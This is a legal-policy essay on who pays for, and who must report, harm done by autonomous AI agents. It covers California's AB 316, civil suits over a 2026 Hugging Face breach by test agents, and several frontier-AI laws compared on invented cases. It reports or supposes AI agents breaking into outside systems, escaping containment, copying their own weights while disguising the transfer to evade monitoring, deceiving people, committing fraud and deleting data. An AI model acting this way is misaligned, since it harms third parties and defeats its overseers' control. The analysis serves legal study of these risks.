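Most laws and bills on frontier models govern what developers must plan for, report or submit for approval. These rules don't compensate a wholesaler whose computers an AI agent has broken into. To recover its losses, the wholesaler has to sue, but the retail chain that used the agent and the developer may both truthfully say they never asked for a break-in. California has limited this defense.

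### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section has been in force since 1 January 2026 and bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and reports that some AI developers had tried to use this defence. The ban is narrow because it creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff must still prove an existing claim, such as negligence. It also applies only in civil cases, not criminal ones.

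Under the California Civil Code, defendants keep their other defences and can offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning how the blame should be divided. The first version of the bill, from January 2025, did not spell this out. Amendments in September clarified which defences and evidence remained, according to a floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025).

If the wholesaler sued over the shortcut break-in, in which a manager asked only for a price comparison, neither the chain nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The developer could still argue that the break-in did not cause the wholesaler's losses, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the chain was at fault for giving the agent too much access.

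A developer can use the foreseeability defence to reintroduce much of what AB 316 excludes. It can't argue that the agent chose the break-in by itself, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected that choice. The wholesaler can rebut the second argument, unlike the first, by pointing to earlier break-ins by similar agents.

### Negligence and what a developer should expect

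Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a loss that the breach caused. Krook thinks negligence is a poor fit for users of AI agents because the harm must also be foreseeable. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the email program and write a message. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and the user can't foresee them all.

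*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) finds that liability under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, currently depends in AI cases on how much control the user had over the output and how well the developer could foresee the system's uses and harms. An agent reduces the user's control, which makes the developer a more natural defendant. But the developer may never have heard of the task or anyone involved in it.

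Much therefore depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. A developer could well predict that an agent with hacking skills might get past a login that blocked it, even though no developer could predict that it would copy this wholesaler's price list. Courts generally require defendants to foresee only the kind of harm, not its exact details, so the disclosures of 2026 should help later plaintiffs. Krook also expects negligence to become more useful as the risks of agents become better known.

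If a developer built a high-risk system and failed to reduce the risk, *Operational Agency* rejects the argument that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, because the developer should have guarded against that very harm. A user's malicious prompt, however, could shift most of the blame to the user.

The argument for holding the developer liable is persuasive if the developer was careless. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still broke into the wholesaler's system, the developer was not negligent, and the wholesaler bears the loss. American courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm, which may be the only harm that copying a price list causes.

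### Product liability and models that nobody sold

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic legal tools for harm from AI-driven products such as self-driving cars. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in how it made or designed a product, or in the warnings it gave. An AI agent that breaks into computers to complete a price comparison seems clearly defective.

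Proving the defect may be difficult, though. *Law Proofing the Future* raises the problem of tracing harm to a coding choice, imperfect training data or an unforeseeable interaction between parts of a system. It also describes a suit against General Motors by a motorcyclist hit by a self-driving test vehicle. The parties disputed how much of the driving the human safety driver had done and how much the machine had done.

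Product liability fits much less well when the break-in happens during training and there is no user. The standard American definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, covers defects present "at the time of sale or distribution". A developer that is still training a model has not sold or distributed it. OpenAI could argue the same about the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

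Some proposals would settle whether an AI model is a product. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. A bill text published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee would make every AI system a "covered product". It would also count a developer as a "deployer" when it operates a system for its own commercial use. That could cover everyday internal use, but a developer might argue that a safety test is not commercial use.

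### Treating the agent like an employee

Employers, even careful ones, generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. This rule would favor the wholesaler. At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, compared AI agents to employees. Johnson reports that Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face breach. Ohm said the result would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession.

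Comparing the model to an employee shows how serious its conduct was, but the rule on employer liability doesn't carry over easily. An employer is usually liable because an employee committed a legal wrong, and a model can't commit one because it is not a legal person. Contract law attributes an electronic agent's deals to the person who uses it, but that rule doesn't cover harm to people outside the contract.

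It is also unclear who would take the employer's place. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a technical paper on blockchains, recommends starting with liability for the agent's "human creator or operator". In the shortcut break-in, the creator and operator are two different companies, the developer and the retail chain.

Employers usually aren't liable for what employees do purely for their own ends. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system to get prices is still doing its job, but the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training wasn't, and an employer probably wouldn't be liable for a human employee who did the same. Applied to AI, this exception would protect developers most when their systems behaved most strangely, even though it is meant to protect employees' private lives, which agents don't have.

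### Whose intent counts in a computer break-in

Criminal liability is harder to establish than these civil claims. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that access was unauthorised and that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. Johnson cites Justice Department policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorised.

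In the Hugging Face breach, the agents themselves came closest to that awareness. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). LASST cites METR's finding that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The same statement from a human hacker would be powerful evidence of intent.

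American courts are unlikely to treat an AI model as the one accessing a computer. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that Perplexity's users send the agent to do things such as buy toilet paper on Amazon. Those users wanted the agent to visit the site, but when an agent breaks into a system without being asked, nobody may have wanted it to go there.

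The OpenAI employees who ran the test wanted the agents to hack, but only inside the test. A prosecutor would have to argue that this intention extended to a real company the employees had not chosen as a target, and that argument is hard to reconcile with the policy's focus on what the defendant knew.

Another possibility is to rely on what the company learned from earlier incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. She thinks that by the third or fourth incident, the conduct is "at a minimum knowing". Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the current CFAA for these hacks.

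Bailey's view seems more consistent with the policy. A company that knows its agents might break in somewhere may be reckless, but it does not necessarily know that they are breaking into Hugging Face. Kajunju's argument is much stronger in a negligence case, where the danger only had to be foreseeable. The criminal case would be stronger if staff saw an attack under way and let it continue, but prosecutors would still have to show that those employees, or the company, accessed the system.

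Robert Morris was convicted under the CFAA for releasing the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, even though he had not meant to cause such disruption. Some people compare the breaches to this case, but Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI's staff intended that.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that, as of 13 October, no prosecutor had filed charges over the breaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators", according to the same article. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology.

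### The civil suits

At least three civil suits draw on the 2026 breaches. All are in California state court in San Francisco, and all rely at least partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

| Plaintiff | Date | Defendants | Main claim | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | 29 September | OpenAI | OpenAI broke California's hacking law | A ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents |
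| Four advocacy groups | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | The companies are building systems they can't control | A halt to further development |
| State of California | 16 November | OpenAI | OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public | Court orders, penalties and surrender of profits |

LASST's case will probably be the most direct test of AB 316. LASST's position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Including those who cause the access makes it easier to connect a company to its agents' conduct.

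AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May, that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July, and that it restarted the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July. If the allegations are right, OpenAI had good reason to know that its test environment was insecure, but it is less clear that OpenAI knew its agents would attack another company.

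LASST must also show that it suffered an injury, although the agents never entered its computers. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. OpenAI might argue that this is not the kind of harm AB 316 covers, since the statute refers to harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face would be a much more natural plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the company was not taking action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

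California's own case does not depend on the agents' state of mind. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It blames OpenAI for deciding to test models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when the company knew the models were dangerous. The state claims a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, so it does not have to find an employee who intended the hack.

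According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure does not show how serious each event was, but it makes the Hugging Face breach harder to call unforeseeable. OpenAI also says, according to the complaint, that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. However, OpenAI's July disclosure had credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. The discrepancy matters because the state accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring.

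*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces. That is a weak defence, because if every lab has the problem, OpenAI should have known about it. The response may still be a fair complaint about the state's priorities.

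The advocacy groups' suit is much broader. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other incidents, including a false report that an AI system sent to the Philadelphia police. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. A judge who found against the companies might well prefer a narrower order, such as one requiring secure test environments.

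More suits are possible. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the breach, and asked a court in September to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

### Liability without proof of fault

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, so the wholesaler would have a claim against the developer in the shortcut and userless break-ins. The result in the ordered break-in depends on whose intention counts, because the manager intended the intrusion and the developer did not. Congress would also need to specify whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution still has to pay.

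A rule that imposes liability for an AI system's harm without proof of carelessness is a form of strict liability. The law already holds owners of dangerous wild animals strictly liable. The tiger's owner in Jack Nelson's comparison would generally have to pay for a mauling even if the cage had an excellent lock.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the "absence of human control", so a court would not need to decide how closely anyone had supervised the system. The bill would not help a wholesaler whose price list was stolen, because that harm is not catastrophic.

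Supporters argue that strict liability gives companies a better reason to be careful. A developer that must pay for any harm will look for whatever precautions work, including ones no regulator has thought of. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with a company that only asks "what boxes they have to check" to satisfy the attorney general. The Future of Life Institute adds that developers would have an incentive to make models safe before release. Strict liability has a further advantage when the behaviour was unrequested, because the developer usually knows far more than the victim about why the model acted as it did.

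The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good answer if developers also receive most of the benefits of their work. If much of the benefit goes to the public, a developer that pays for all the harm might abandon a model that would have done more good than harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite policy in 2025. Her RISE Act would give developers conditional protection from liability in return for disclosing information about their models (VentureBeat, 2025).

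Strict liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. The advocacy groups' complaint cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, liability does little to make the developer guard against an even larger one. Strict liability works better for break-ins like the wholesaler's, where the developer can afford to pay and the victim may struggle to prove what went wrong.

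## How the definitions compare on the same set of facts

A lawsuit can settle who pays for harm done by an AI agent, but whether the developer had to report the event depends on the definitions in the laws and bills on frontier models. The same event can meet some of those definitions but not others. The table compares SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it, New York's RAISE Act as first passed, the wording that three states now share, the EU's Code of Practice, and the 2025 U.S. Senate bill.

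| Text | Request test | Supervision test | Type of conduct | Harm threshold | Report due before harm? | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, for incidents: behaviour "other than at the request of a user" | Yes, for disasters: "limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | Disasters: crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Incidents: any unrequested behaviour | Mass casualties or $500 million | Yes, if the incident demonstrably increases the risk of disaster | Reporting duty applies; ban on dangerous uses does not |
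| RAISE Act, first version | Same as SB 1047 | Yes, for disasters: "no meaningful human intervention" | Same as SB 1047 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Yes, if the incident is demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Reporting duty applies; ban on dangerous deployment does not |
| Shared state wording | None | Yes: "no meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; also evading control or deceiving the developer | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion; any injury for loss of control | Only for some deception of the developer | Reporting duty applies, except to deception that a test was designed to elicit |
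| EU Code | None | None, though companies must consider oversight when they assess risk | Any that leads to a listed result | No figure; "serious" harm, or one death | Arguably, if a model copies out its own weights | Covers the whole life of a model, but the AI Act may exclude tests |
| 2025 Senate bill | Yes, very broad: departing from what designers or operators instructed or intended | None | Almost any such departure, plus scheming and attempts | None for most behaviour | No duty to report at all | Definition applies; government also runs tests |

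The table leaves out biological and similar weapons, which the American texts cover separately. The three states share one row because, as Arnold and Llerena note, they define a critical safety incident identically.

The four cases below are invented. In each one, every text is in force, the model and developer are large enough to be covered, and the developer has signed the EU Code. The reporting duties fall on the developer, not on the business that uses the agent.

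### A deleted database

An engineer at a software firm asks a coding agent to make a client's website faster but doesn't mention the client's customer database. While nobody is monitoring the agent, it deletes the database to free up space, and rebuilding it costs $2 million.

Under **SB 1047**, the developer probably has nothing to report. No one requested the deletion, but the loss is only 0.4% of the bill's $500 million threshold, and one lost database hardly increases the risk of a disaster.

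**RAISE Act, first version.** A report is a little more likely, because the deletion only has to be evidence of increased risk. Suppose the model has a fault that makes it delete data whenever a disk is full. At $2 million each, 500 deletions would reach the Act's $1 billion threshold. The developer could argue that no number of deletions would qualify, because a person who deleted a database by mistake would usually not have committed a crime. SB 1047 has a catch-all for comparable "grave harms" that might cover the deletions anyway, but the RAISE Act has no such provision.

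Under the **shared state wording**, no report is due because the loss is too small, nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer. Even if the agent had faked a backup to hide the deletion from the client, no report would be due, because the client is not the developer. It is also harder to add up losses from several deletions under this wording, since the damage must arise from "a single incident".

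Under the EU Code, the developer may have to report serious harm to property within 15 days. The Code gives no figure for "serious", and a $2 million loss could close a small business but would barely affect a large bank. The Code also doesn't specify whether lost data counts as harm to property, whereas the Illinois General Assembly defined property to include intangible property.

The 15 days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the engineer's firm might never tell the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and to make it easier for users and others to report them.

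Under the **Senate bill**, this is a "loss-of-control scenario" because the agent went beyond what its operator intended, but the developer has no duty to report it.

### A fraud in front of an employee

A company tells an AI sales agent to sell as many home batteries as it can. The agent promises buyers a government rebate that does not exist, and 300,000 customers lose an average of $4,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. An employee can pause the agent at any time but never does, and the dashboard she watches shows sales and complaints but not the agent's conversations.

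**SB 1047.** This is very likely a critical harm. The loss is more than twice the threshold, the fraud would be a crime if a person committed it knowingly, and someone who can't see the conversations provides only limited supervision. The developer would have to report the agent's unrequested lies because they increased the risk of critical harm, which is not itself on the bill's list of reportable incidents.

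Under the **first version of the RAISE Act**, the developer would also have to report this, because the Act lists "a known incidence of critical harm" as a safety incident. The employee watched but did not intervene, so her presence probably doesn't prevent the Act from applying.

**Shared state wording.** The crimes listed include "theft by false pretense", and the loss exceeds $1 billion. A developer could still raise two objections:

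- The employee provided meaningful oversight, because she saw the complaints and could have paused the agent. The state would reply that she could not see the lies. If the dashboard had shown her 40 conversations a day, the developer would have a better argument, even if the customers lost just as much.
- There was no "single incident", only 300,000 sales with a loss of $4,000 each. This argument is weak if the agent repeated one false promise. It is stronger if the agent invented a different lie for each region and no region lost $1 billion.

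The state could avoid the argument about oversight if the agent had also hidden complaints from the dashboard. The agent might then have evaded its user's control, which is a separate way to meet the definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on how closely the agent was supervised.

What the agent sold could also matter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a loss in the value of equity does not count as property loss. If the agent had sold worthless shares, the developer might rely on that exclusion, and the customers would reply that they had lost the cash they paid.

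**EU Code.** The developer must report serious harm to property within 15 days. It makes no difference that an employee was watching.

Under the Senate bill, the fraud qualifies if the company wanted honest sales. If its managers wanted the agent to lie, the agent did what its operators intended, and the fraud would qualify mainly if it broke rules the developer had set.

### An escaped copy

A developer is testing an unreleased model's coding skill on an isolated system. The model copies its weights to an outside server, where staff find and delete the copy nine days later. The copy does nothing before then, and nobody suffers a loss.

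**SB 1047** lists the "escape of the model weights" separately from unrequested behaviour, so the developer does not have to determine whether its testers are users. But an escape counts only if it increased the risk of a critical harm. This one probably did, since for nine days the developer could not shut down the escaped copy.

The bill's wording is also ambiguous. An incident must increase "the risk of a critical harm occurring by means of" one of the listed events. This could mean that the escape itself must increase the risk, or that something must increase the risk of a future critical harm caused by an escape. On the second reading, a serious vulnerability in the test system might be reportable even if no weights left it.

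**RAISE Act, first version.** The developer must report the escape within 72 hours of learning of it, but only if the escape is evidence of increased risk. That should be easy to show if the developer had believed the system was secure.

Under the wording that the state laws share, the developer probably has nothing to report, since the removal of weights and a loss of control each count only if they cause death or injury. Only the deception clause could apply. It would not apply if the model used a connection that someone had left open, because that involves no deception. If the model labelled the transfer as a routine backup to get past the monitoring system, the developer might have to report it, but only if the episode also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

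**EU Code.** The Code's five-day deadline covers "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which includes a model transferring its own weights out of secure storage. But the Code provides that the AI Act's definitions prevail over its own, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. A company could therefore argue that a harmless escape is not a serious incident. The European Commission could reply that this reading would make the reference to self-exfiltration almost pointless.

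Even if the company won that argument, the escape would probably be a near miss, which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A company may have to update its risk report on a similar model already on sale if a near miss materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This duty to update could be the most useful one in the case, because an unreleased model may have no risk report of its own. The company must normally give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. The Act's exclusion for testing could still defeat a claim that the company had to report the test itself.

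Under the **Senate bill**, the escape is a loss-of-control scenario. The bill also counts attempts, so a firewall that stopped the transfer would make little difference. The developer would not have to tell anyone unless the Energy Department asked.

### An attack that spreads

A criminal tells an agent to shut down one company's computers and then goes to bed. The agent does $200 million of damage to that company. It also attacks 30 others that the criminal never named, which lose $30 million each, or $900 million altogether. The total damage is $1.1 billion.

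Under **SB 1047**, the event is a critical harm whether or not the first company's loss counts, because $900 million is well over the threshold. Under the request test, one attack was requested and 30 were not. This distinction hardly affects the duty to report, because the bill separately lists the "unauthorized use" of a model to cause critical harm. A developer whose terms forbid hacking could not easily claim that this use was authorised.

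**RAISE Act, first version.** The first company's $200 million matters here, because the total is only just above $1 billion. The text that AGORA reproduces generally excludes harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor". The exclusion does not apply if three things are true:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
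3. A different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

If the criminal "inflicted" the $200 million loss and the exclusion applies, the remaining $900 million is not a critical harm. The developer would probably have to report anyway, since 30 unrequested attacks are good evidence of increased risk.

**Shared state wording.** The developer would probably have to report, because the agent carried out a cyberattack without supervision and the law has no exclusion for intervening humans. The damage must arise from a single incident "involving" such conduct, which suggests the whole $1.1 billion would count even if the criminal had watched the first attack.

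The result could change if the criminal had stayed up and approved every step. The definition doesn't require human oversight to be lawful or aimed at preventing harm, so a developer could argue that a criminal who carefully directed all 31 attacks had provided meaningful oversight and that the clause did not apply. A court might well reject that argument as absurd, but a few extra words in the statute would have ruled it out.

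**EU Code.** The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, or within two if the attacks seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer may be able to cover all 31 attacks in one report, because the Code lets companies combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period.

Under the Senate bill, if the criminal is an "operator", the 30 extra attacks qualify because they went beyond what the criminal intended. If only the developer's customers or staff are operators, all 31 attacks qualify as long as the developer had forbidden hacking.

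### "Limited" or "no meaningful" oversight

One attentive employee might provide enough supervision to take a system outside the state laws' definitions, but this would probably still count as "limited" supervision under SB 1047.

"Limited" also covers most ordinary use of agents, so SB 1047 relies on its other conditions to exclude harmless behaviour. The wording "no meaningful" excludes more, but supervision that is meaningful for one kind of harm can be useless for another. Suppose an employee reads a random 5% of an agent's 10,000 actions. If 60 of those actions are lies, the chance of reading at least one is about 95%, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. If only one action is harmful, such as deleting a database, the chance of reading it is 5%, and the data may already be gone when the employee does.

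A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by making the test whether someone had the power to stop the conduct that caused the harm and could have noticed it in time. The employee with the dashboard had the power to stop the fraud, but a court would still need to decide whether the complaints should have alerted her.

### Broad requests

The manager who said "sell as many as you can" might have requested a goal, a method or a particular act. SB 1047's phrase can be read in two ways, and neither is workable. If requesting a goal means requesting everything that serves it, the manager requested the fraud. If it means requesting only the acts the manager mentioned, the manager requested none of the sentences the agent wrote, including the true ones.

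A better approach would be to ask what a reasonable person giving that instruction would have expected. By that test, neither the deleted database nor the false rebate was requested. But what a person expects could change with experience. If the manager had discovered similar lies in March and repeated the instruction in April, a court might find that the April request included them.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also don't distinguish between an act the user forbade and one the user never mentioned. The Senate bill lists breaking a rule separately from exceeding the intended scope, which could help testers tell disobedience from poor judgement. But what people "intended" is harder to check than written instructions, because a manager who privately welcomed the lies can later deny it.

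### Who counts as a user

The sales agent could have at least four kinds of user: the developer's testers, the managers who gave it a target, the employee at the dashboard and the customers who talked to it. SB 1047 refers to a request by "a user", so a request from any one of them might be enough. If a customer persuaded the agent to reveal another customer's address, the developer could argue that a user had requested the disclosure, even though the company had forbidden it.

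The Senate bill's phrase "designers or operators" would more naturally exclude the customer. The EU Code's definition of "use" includes a company's own use, which makes it easier to treat testers as users, but this has no effect under the Code because it has no request test. A drafter who wants a request test could refer to the person "authorised to set the agent's task", which would cover the testers and managers but exclude the customer and an outsider who hides instructions on a website.

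### Several agents acting together

One agent often gives tasks to others. Suppose the sales agent tells a second agent to write a brochure about the false rebate. If the sales agent is a "user", the second agent only did what a user requested. SB 1047 defines a "person" as an individual or organisation, which would not include an agent, but it does not require a user to be a person. The sensible solution is to trace the request back to a human, though that gets harder as the chain of agents grows.

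Dividing the work among several agents could also put a scheme outside the crime-if-human test. One agent might write the brochure, another take the payments and a third close the complaints, with none doing enough to commit fraud alone. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act include soliciting and aiding a crime, which helps cover such schemes. The shared state wording does not mention soliciting or aiding.

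The losses are harder to add up if the agents run on different companies' models. Suppose three agents from three developers each cause $400 million of the $1.2 billion loss. Each developer could argue that its model's share was below every threshold. The victims could reasonably reply that the state wording requires only that a developer's model "materially contribute" to the total. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that none of the three laws counts harm that a model caused together with other software unless the model materially contributed. Each developer would therefore have a reason to blame the others' agents.

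Of the five texts, only the EU Code expressly lists "colluding" with other AI systems as a source of risk, alongside poor coordination and conflict between AI systems. Companies must consider these when they look for risks, but the Code has no guidance on how to divide responsibility after an incident.

### Proving what a model was trying to do

Several definitions depend on something like purpose. Fraud requires a person to know that a statement is false, the state laws cover deception used "to subvert" controls, and the Senate bill refers to goals and attempts. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is especially hard to establish if it depends on an agent's intentions.

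Investigators can still gather evidence. In the battery case, they might find that, before promising the rebate, the agent had opened a document stating that none existed. They could also replay the same sales conversations with and without a sales target. If the agent lied in 80 of 100 conversations with the target and in 5 of 100 without it, the lies were probably a means of meeting the target. That would be good evidence of what drove the behaviour, but a court would still have to decide whether this amounted to the knowledge that fraud requires.

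The EU Code partly avoids the problem by defining deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. The false rebate would meet this definition whether or not the agent knew it was false. An honest but persistent error would also meet it, so the definition is better suited to assessing risk than to punishing anyone.

The European Commission also expects more useful evidence than the states do. Under the Code, a company's final report must analyse the root cause of the incident, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years. The states require little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, which may not be enough for a regulator to tell an apparently deliberate lie from a mistake.

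The Code's list of risk sources includes "lawlessness", which could serve as an alternative to the crime-if-human test. The Code describes it as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that people in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of those affected. In the battery fraud, a regulator could ask what care a human salesperson should have taken before promising a rebate, without first deciding what the agent knew.

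## Whether autonomous conduct should be regulated separately from misuse

If the law treated harm the same way whether or not a person had ordered it, courts would have much less need to establish what a model was trying to do. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by applying the same duties to misuse and to loss of control. The American state laws instead have separate clauses for a model that commits crimes unsupervised, evades control or deceives its developer.

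Senator Scott Wiener, Representative Sara Jacobs and the chief executive of Hugging Face have each called for rules on what AI agents do without being asked. OpenAI and Anthropic also separate autonomous conduct from misuse in their own planning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate category of risk, as does the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats "caused largely by model actions" and excludes those in which people's intentional harmful acts play a central role. Developers can therefore assess the two separately, but this doesn't show that legislatures should regulate them separately, because a court has to apply the categories in a statute even if they stop working, whereas a company can revise its own at any time.

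### An offence without an offender

Laws against misuse work partly by deterrence. A manager considering ordering an AI agent to break in and get a price list may be deterred by the risk of a criminal record, and the police can arrest him if he goes ahead. If the agent chose to break in on its own, there may be no guilty person to deter or arrest.

But the law can still deter the developer, which trained the agent and decided how to contain it. Negligence law does this without defining autonomy, and so does California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI. This approach works well once somebody has suffered a loss, but less well for a near miss, where nobody has a loss to sue over, or for a kind of harm that no developer had reason to expect. The lack of an offender is therefore a reason to give developers duties that apply before harm occurs, but only a weak reason to create special penalties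 afterwards.

### Safeguards that depend on a bad request

Developers prevent misuse partly by training models to refuse harmful requests and by closing the accounts of people who keep making them. Neither measure would help in the shortcut break-in, because the manager asked for a price comparison, which no model should refuse, and the account belongs to an ordinary customer.

*Incident Report* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer during an exercise in breaking into a simulated network. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The institute had not told the agents to avoid such tactics because, with earlier models, it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well needed that instruction.

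Other safeguards work whether or not a user requested the harmful action. A filter can block attack code regardless of who wanted it, and an agent with no internet connection can't attack a stranger in either case. The institute's experience does not show that ordinary safeguards would have failed, because it had switched off the developers' hacking filters and left the internet connection open. A law could cover both kinds of case by requiring protection against dangerous actions rather than dangerous users. Legislators would still need to know about unrequested behaviour, since a company that thinks only about bad users may never build that protection.

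### Danger before release

An unreleased model has no outside users to ban. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a document Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intends to use only internally. A rule that applies at release would not cover that model. The commentary also lists an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

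Misuse can also happen before release. An employee could use an unreleased model to attack a rival, or a thief could steal it. On this view, the gap in the law is about timing, and a rule that covers internal use would close it for both misuse and autonomous conduct. That seems right as a matter of drafting, but legislators are more likely to close the gap if they take autonomy seriously. If misuse were the only danger, a company could reasonably say that it vets its staff and guards against theft. Those precautions would not stop an agent from escaping during a test run by careful and honest employees.

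### Who sees the first signs

Unlike the developer, the public can't read a model's activity logs. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary policy for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI decides what goes into these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had distinguished between an incident with security consequences for a third party and one that looked to it like a research finding. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The article notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has reporting deadlines, but those reports go to officials, not the public.

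The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a company free to classify an early warning as research and publish it months later or not at all. A legal duty to report would limit that freedom.

However, outsiders sometimes notice incidents first. The UK institute detected its agents' activity on 28 July, and OpenAI (2026) says it learned of its own model's part in this on 3 August. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, told the company about a separate incident on 29 July. Hugging Face discovered the July breach on its own systems. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread among many parties, as it is in other industries. One study they cite estimated that airlines and others report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

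This is a good reason to let testers, customers and victims file reports, in addition to requiring developers to. Outside reports don't help with signs that are visible only inside the company. If a model falsifies a log during training and harms nobody outside, only the developer can find out.

### Many agents acting at once

Agents can work in large numbers and faster than the people responsible for them. The activity at the UK institute lasted from 25 to 28 July. Without any person arranging it, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

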